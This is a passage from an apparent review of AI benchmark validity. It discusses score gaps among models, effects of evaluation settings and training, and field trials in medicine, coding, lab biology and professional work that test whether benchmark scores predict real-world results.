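Extended reasoning raised Qwen3.5 397B's score by 3.2 points, from 91.2% to 94.4%, which is more than the 2.1-point gap between that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the next tier. The results table does not give reasoning settings for the proprietary models, so it is unclear how much their scores reflect the models rather than the settings.

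All three leaders scored close to the maximum, which makes the gaps between them look small. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.5% of the marks and Qwen3.6 27B lost 7.8%, more than twice as many. In log-odds the gap is about 0.85, nearly the same as between A and B on the medium grid questions, where their scores differed by 15 points.

The scoring could also have affected the comparison. Each country counts for a third of the overall score. For the United States and China, that third is split equally between multiple-choice questions and written answers, so 117 American written answers, about 1% of the items, determine a sixth of the score. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B judged the written answers and were also in the comparison. Their combined marks agreed well with those of three experts on a sample of 500 answers (a weighted kappa of 0.783), but this doesn't rule out some bias towards Qwen models. If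 the judges gave Qwen3.5 397B three points too many on written answers, its overall score would be one point too high. On the Indian exams, which have only multiple-choice questions and needed no judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Qwen3.5 397B by 4.6 points and Qwen3.6 27B by 10.2. These larger gaps may simply reflect what the models know about Indian school subjects, but they show how much the result depends on the exam.

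To separate the leading models more clearly, the team built a harder set of 1,050 questions that at least one of them had got wrong. The spread among these models grew from 12.6 to 37.1 points, and their order changed. This adversarial selection was uneven because the set includes all of the top model's errors but only a sample of the other models' errors, so the new order should not replace the old one.

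### Whether the remaining weakness is in teaching knowledge

Li, Zhang and colleagues also argue that the models' main weakness is pedagogical content knowledge, or knowing how to make a particular subject understandable to particular learners, rather than general teaching principles or model size. Three kinds of evidence are relevant to this claim, but none supports it strongly.

First, all three leaders did better on general teaching principles than on subject exams, by 2.6 to 4.1 points. But the label "subject-specific pedagogical expertise" comes from the exam module, not from what each question requires. It covers all the Indian questions, including those from papers in subjects such as chemistry and economics, so a model that gets a chemistry question wrong may not know the chemistry.

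The breakdown by subject suggests that this happens often. Qwen3.6 27B scored 100% on the American mathematics exams but 82.0% on the Indian language exams, where the best score was 98.8%. The team attributes the small model's weaknesses to limited memorised and regional knowledge. Subject scores rose steadily with model size and improved with extended reasoning, but scores on general teaching principles did not consistently do either. This suggests that larger models are more likely to close the gap in subject exams than in general principles.

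For the third kind of evidence, experts classified 150 wrong answers from each leader. Errors related to teaching made up 17.3% of the small model's errors and 52.0% of the top model's. But the small model makes more than twice as many errors, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.5% and 1.9% of all questions. Teaching errors therefore hardly change with capability while other errors become rarer, which suggests that larger models don't fix teaching errors. However, only one of the four categories counted as teaching errors concerns subject-specific teaching. The others are diagnosing learners, general teaching principles and knowledge of the education system. Lack of subject knowledge was the largest single category for every leader.

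Matched questions would test the claim more directly. For each topic, such as adding fractions, the benchmark's makers could write one question that asks for the answer to a problem and another that asks why a pupil got that problem wrong. A model that passed the first and failed the second would lack teaching knowledge rather than mathematical knowledge.

### Matching the best model through domain training

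Statistical tests on FrontierMat do not clearly separate proprietary from open-weight models. Chen, Huang and colleagues used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps two models' scores on randomly chosen problems and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears. GPT-6-Astra (53.7%) scored significantly higher than both open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%). GPT-6-Sol (51.4%) did not differ significantly from DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Claude Opus 5.5 (47.3%) did not differ significantly from either open-weight model. When the team resampled the problems, the two OpenAI models stayed ahead of the other three in 94% of the samples, so any split into two groups would be between OpenAI's models and the rest.

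Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the small open model that the team trained on materials science, uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Its training had three main stages:

1. The model read about 11 billion tokens of text, nearly four-fifths of it materials science literature.
2. It learned from 133,000 examples of questions and instructions with good responses, about 23,000 of them about materials.
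3. Extra modules learned to imitate a copy of the model that could see evidence about each problem at the micro, meso or macro scale. During the test, the trained model saw only the problem.

After training, the small model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, slightly above GPT-6-Astra's 53.7% and well within that model's 95% interval (48.9% to 58.4%). The training closed the 17-point gap with almost no increase in the small model's size, so using a larger model was not the only way to close it. An evaluator who saw only the earlier scores might have attributed the gap to GPT-6-Astra's being a frontier model.

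It is less clear how much of the 18.7-point gain reflects better materials science. The best evidence comes from other benchmarks, which show that the training improved more than the model's score on one test. The model gained 14.0 points on MatSciBench, which uses university textbook problems, and 8.6 on a set of yes/no questions about materials research. On MaScQA, the exam-based benchmark, it went from 94.8% to 94.9%, but it had little room to improve. Its average on six general benchmarks rose slightly, from 79.0% to 79.8%, despite a fall of 2.3 points on MMLU.

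Some of the gain may still be specific to FrontierMat. The training data contained none of the benchmark's problems, options or answers, but the team does not report removing the articles on which the problems are based. It held out papers from 2026 and a random 1% of the rest, but many of the source articles date from 2022 to 2025, so the model could have been trained on some of the results it later had to predict. The training literature was also mainly about composites and two-dimensional materials, and the benchmark has an unusually large share of composites.

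The model may also have learned to handle the answer format. Its training examples included multiple-choice questions with several correct options and about 3,400 items in a format similar to the benchmark's. FrontierMat penalises a wrong choice more than an omission, which favours cautious answers. On problems with several correct options, four of the five general-purpose models chose all the right options plus at least one wrong one 35% to 49% of the time. GPT-6-Astra did so 19% of the time, and the newly trained model 5%. Most of the new model's gain came from these problems, on which its score rose from 16.1% to 38.3%. Choosing fewer unsupported options might reflect a better grasp of what experiments establish, or just a more cautious approach to this kind of question.

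Training the same model on similar question formats without the materials literature would help separate the two explanations. The team ran some experiments of this kind on a 0.8-billion-parameter model but tested only the scale-related methods, not the literature as a whole. Those methods added 0.3 to 2.5 points on FrontierMat, so they probably account for only part of the larger model's gain.

### Reasoning effort, tools and persistence

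A gap between tiers can also come from how evaluators run the models. AutoformBench shows how large these effects can be. Arnal and colleagues reran four models at lower reasoning settings:

| Model | Main setting | Lower setting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9% | 33.4% | −25.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5% | 39.9% | −12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 59.8% | −2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0 |

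At the lower setting, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen from third place to last of nine if the other models had kept their main settings. Running every model at a setting with the same name would not make the comparison fair, because companies define the names differently. Using each model's highest setting has a similar problem. At those settings on FrontierMat, the typical response used about 5,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 2,200 for GPT-6-Astra.

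The tools available to the models affect the score gap just as much. On 230 of the AutoformBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 64.3% when they could search a library of proofs, check their work and try again. With a single attempt and no tools, they solved 2.6% and 1.3%. Testing only under those conditions would have missed most of the difference between them. Removing only the tool that compiles the full proof more than doubled the gap. On a sample of 72 tasks, the number Sol solved fell from 43 or 44 to 39, while the number Gemini solved fell from between 36 and 38 to 24.

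Even an instruction to keep trying can create or remove a score gap. If a model gave up before using 10% of its $200 budget for a task, the software prompted it to continue. Claude Fable 5 solved 181 tasks and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180. Without the instruction, Fable would still have solved 181 but DeepSeek only 141, so an evaluator who left it out could have reported a 12-point gap.

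Changing the software that runs the model and repeating the runs both affected results less than expected. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software, and 211 in the benchmark's standard software. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the standard software, which gives a paired interval for the difference of about −1 to 5 points. Over three runs of the 72-task sample, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each had the same result every time on 69 tasks.

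### Checks for a claim about tiers

A claim that one tier has a capability another lacks should pass these checks:

1. Several models represent each tier, and the gap between tiers is large compared with the differences within them.
2. The paired interval excludes zero for the questions that the claim is about. An interval for the whole benchmark is not enough to support a claim about its hard questions.
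3. The gap remains substantial with the mix of topics and difficulty that the user expects.
4. If scores are near the ceiling, the conclusion also holds in log-odds or in the ratio of error rates.
5. Experts have rechecked the answer keys of the items that account for the gap, particularly those that strong models fail.
6. Every model had the same tools, the same instructions about when to stop, and a comparable budget for reasoning. Since no single definition of a comparable budget is fair to everyone, evaluators should report scores at several levels of cost or tokens.
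7. The gap also appears on new questions in another format, with a judge that is not one of the competing models.
8. If the claim gives a cause, such as model size, the comparison holds other causes fixed. Models of different sizes from one family, with similar training, are better evidence than the leaders of two tiers.

Few published comparisons could pass all eight, but a weaker claim needs to pass fewer. A company that only wants to know which of two models does better on its own questions can concentrate on the second, third and sixth.

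## Field studies and trials: whether benchmark scores predict results in use

Field studies and trials provide predictive evidence by comparing benchmark scores with a result that researchers measure independently, such as how many faults engineers diagnose correctly with a model's help. ADeLe's forecasts of success on new items do not provide this kind of evidence, because those items also came from benchmarks.

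Suppose an electricity company gives model A to half its engineers and model B to the other half, and senior colleagues decide which of the engineers' fault reports to accept. On the 200 grid-protection questions, A scored 85.5% and B scored 73%. If the colleagues accept 60% of the reports written with A and 55% of those written with B, the benchmark correctly predicted which model would do better, but not the size of the gap or the acceptance rate for either model. The company only needs to know which model is better to choose between two that cost the same. It needs the size of the gap to decide whether A is worth a higher price, and the acceptance rates to decide whether either model is good enough.

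Benchmark scores can fail to predict results in use because the test items differ from real cases, or because people get worse results with a model than it achieved in testing. The work may also need tools, information or physical skills that the benchmark did not involve, and the people who judge it may apply a different standard from the answer key. A better benchmark could fix only some of these problems.

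### Exam questions and hospital records

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, by Ahmed Alaa's team, compares MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, with records from a large academic hospital. The correct answer to each question was a drug or a diagnosis. The team found ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the patient's plan, and tested whether seven models could make those real decisions. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other three.

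| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Cases whose matching question the model got right | Cases whose matching question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

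Every model did worse on the hospital cases, and the ranking of the models changed. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about zero, although with seven models the 95% interval is roughly −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, so its low score may partly reflect caution or formatting rather than missing knowledge.

The team concludes that a correct MedQA answer does little to predict success on similar real cases, because the third column of percentages is not much higher than the second. But the second column includes the cases in the third, so it is fairer to compare the last two columns, which differ by 27 to 36 points for four of the seven models. For those models, answers to individual questions had some predictive value, even though total scores were a poor guide to which model was best.

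A better benchmark could fix much of this. MedQA supplies answer options, leaves out the irrelevant details that fill hospital notes, and has a higher share of diagnostic questions than real practice does. Because hospitals are often reluctant to share records, the team suggests that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own patients and publish only the results. One remaining problem is that a hospital note records what a doctor decided, which is not always the best decision or the only good one.

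### The person between the model and the result

Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a 2026 randomised trial in which people used language models to identify the condition in a described case and choose what to do, from self-care to going to hospital. When the models were given the complete description and worked alone, they named the right condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the models were right 34% and 44% of the time, no better than people without them.

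Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the trial to find where the accuracy on conditions went:

| What the model or user did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model answered a doctor's full description in one prompt | 95% |
| Model answered a patient's own description in one prompt | 83% |
| Model answered over a back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
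| User gave the final answer | 34% |

They attribute the first 31 points of the fall to the benchmark's unrealistic conversations, which its makers could fix, and the last 30 to users' decisions, which they say no benchmark can observe. The split is rough, as they acknowledge, because the size of each step can depend on the order in which the analyst takes them. The last step is also just the part of the fall that the first two did not explain. For the course of action, the models alone were wrong 44% of the time, so most of the shortfall existed before any user was involved.

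A more controlled experiment suggests that changing the answer format can make benchmark scores better predictors of results in use. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement and let them chat with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B before answering. They also tested the models alone. When a model had to reply with a single letter, its accuracy on a subject differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer in its own words, which is an easy change to make, reduced the difference to 10 points.

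The rest of the difference came from the users, who sometimes left out part of a question but also caught some of the models' mistakes. A model's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it, compared with the roughly 0.9 expected if users had made no difference. Chang and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate the users, which raised the correlation between simulated and real results on new questions by more than 20 points. Benchmarks with simulated users could therefore measure some of what Raman and colleagues consider out of reach, but only after researchers have collected data from real users.

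Users can also limit what a stronger model adds. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. On analytical tasks, expert graders gave people without a model an average of 3.5 out of 7. The best models working alone scored above 6. People with a model averaged about 4.3, whether the model was weak or strong. Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse, but participants may not have given the model the whole task, or may have used only parts of its answer. The grades for models working alone would have badly overstated how much a stronger model improved the finished work.

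### Different standards of success

Automated tests can check whether a program works, but a project's maintainers also have to decide whether they want the code. METR (2026) measured the difference between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.

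In a METR study, four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had previously accepted all 47 human solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for the reviewers' strictness and inconsistency. After this correction, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, compared with 35 points before it.

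The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke something else or did not fix the reported problem. More thorough tests could catch many of the functional faults, and a rubric could cover a project's conventions. These additions might also distinguish models with similar benchmark scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

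Each model in the study had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after review, so the study does not show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. A benchmark could also allow for revision, but its makers would need reviewers or a good simulation of them.

Expert approval can also mislead. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which health workers rated notes more favourably when a model had helped write them, and reconsidered some of their diagnoses. Yet they became no better at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. A benchmark that scores models by how much experts like their answers could mislead in the same way.

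### Work away from the screen

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong scores on biology benchmarks carry over to a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, chosen partly for their benchmark scores. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

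So few people finished that the results are consistent with a wide range of effects. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62). The results fit a modest benefit better than a large one. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

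Novices gain more from models when the outcome is a written answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The participants and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the comparison only suggests that difficulty in using a chatbot does not explain the whole laboratory result. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

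Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss an error in the reply. Benchmark makers could collect novices' own questions, just as GDPval's makers tested prompts with less context. But a text-based test cannot measure whether someone can carry out an instruction by hand.

### Whether rankings and gaps carry over

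Most of the results so far concern the level of a score. Knowing whether people do better with the higher-scoring model is more useful for choosing between models, and sometimes they do. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) found that professional translators worked 12.3% faster and produced better translations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train their model. In the later study of consultants, analysts and managers, each year of model progress reduced the time per task by about 8%. These studies show that better models can help, but they measure models by computing power or release date, not by benchmark scores.

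In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers short coding tasks with help from one of seven models or from none. Programmers generally worked faster with models that scored higher on HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Programmers using GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those using the older GPT-3.5.

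The most recent evidence comes from the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it until July 1. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable, with a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout to account for changes that affected everyone.

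With access to Fable, the share of pull requests that developers merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). After five other model upgrades, where developers chose when to switch, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

The study's title goes further than this evidence. Developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement. They were also judging their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the code merged it in 95% of cases, usually within half an hour. This is a far lower standard than METR's maintainers applied. Hua also checked outcomes with more room to change. After upgrades, developers merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than developers who had not switched, but the interval runs from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a useful gain is still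 possible. The study did not measure time saved, and it could detect poor code only through failed checks and later reversals.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give models tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark was misleading because its mix of difficulty differed from that of everyday work. A benchmark with the same mix would have predicted a small difference, but both models would have scored near the maximum.

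| Comparison | Lead on the benchmark | Lead in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Llama 3.1 8B (*ChatBench*) | 25 points | 5 to 9 points in users' accuracy |
| CodeLlama 34B over CodeLlama 7B (*RealHumanEval*) | 19% | Programmers 22.8% faster (2.8 to 38.7) |
| GPT-3.5 over CodeLlama 34B (*RealHumanEval*) | 85% | Programmers 8.3% faster (−11.2 to 24.6) |
| Claude Fable 5 over Claude Opus 4.8 (Hua) | 10.8 points | 1.4 points more pull requests merged (−1.4 to 4.3) |
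| GPT-4 over Llama 3 (hospital records) | 17 points | 20 points behind |

The ranking of models on a benchmark seems to carry over to use more often than the size of the gaps between them does. The ranking clearly reversed only in the hospital comparison, where GPT-4's missing answers may be partly responsible. But two of the intervals include zero, so the results of those studies don't confirm the ranking. A large lead on a benchmark is weak evidence of a large difference in use, particularly when people check the model's work or the tasks are easy.

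*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes judging rankings of AI agents by how well they predict the agents' order on unfamiliar tasks. This is much cheaper than a trial and would expose rankings that depend on the choice of tasks. It would not show what happens when people use the agents, unless the unfamiliar tasks included such use.

### Slow trials and small differences

New models can come out before a trial reports its results. GPT-5 was released during the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025 and reported its results in February 2026. METR's review of code includes no models released after 2025, and the models in *ChatBench* and *RealHumanEval* are older still. The exact figures from these studies probably do not apply to current models. Some of the causes may also have weakened, for example if newer models are better at asking users for missing details, but that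 needs testing.

Researchers are also finding it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. In a METR (2026) trial that paid developers $50 an hour, some would not take part because they might have to do half their work unaided, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks it probably underestimated the benefit.

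Even a well-run trial needs many results to tell two good models apart. If the electricity company's engineers had 85.5% of their reports accepted with model A and 73% with model B, matching the benchmark, about 160 reports per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 60% and 55%, the same chance would require about 1,500 reports per model. A company that stopped at 200 and found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether a gap of that size existed.
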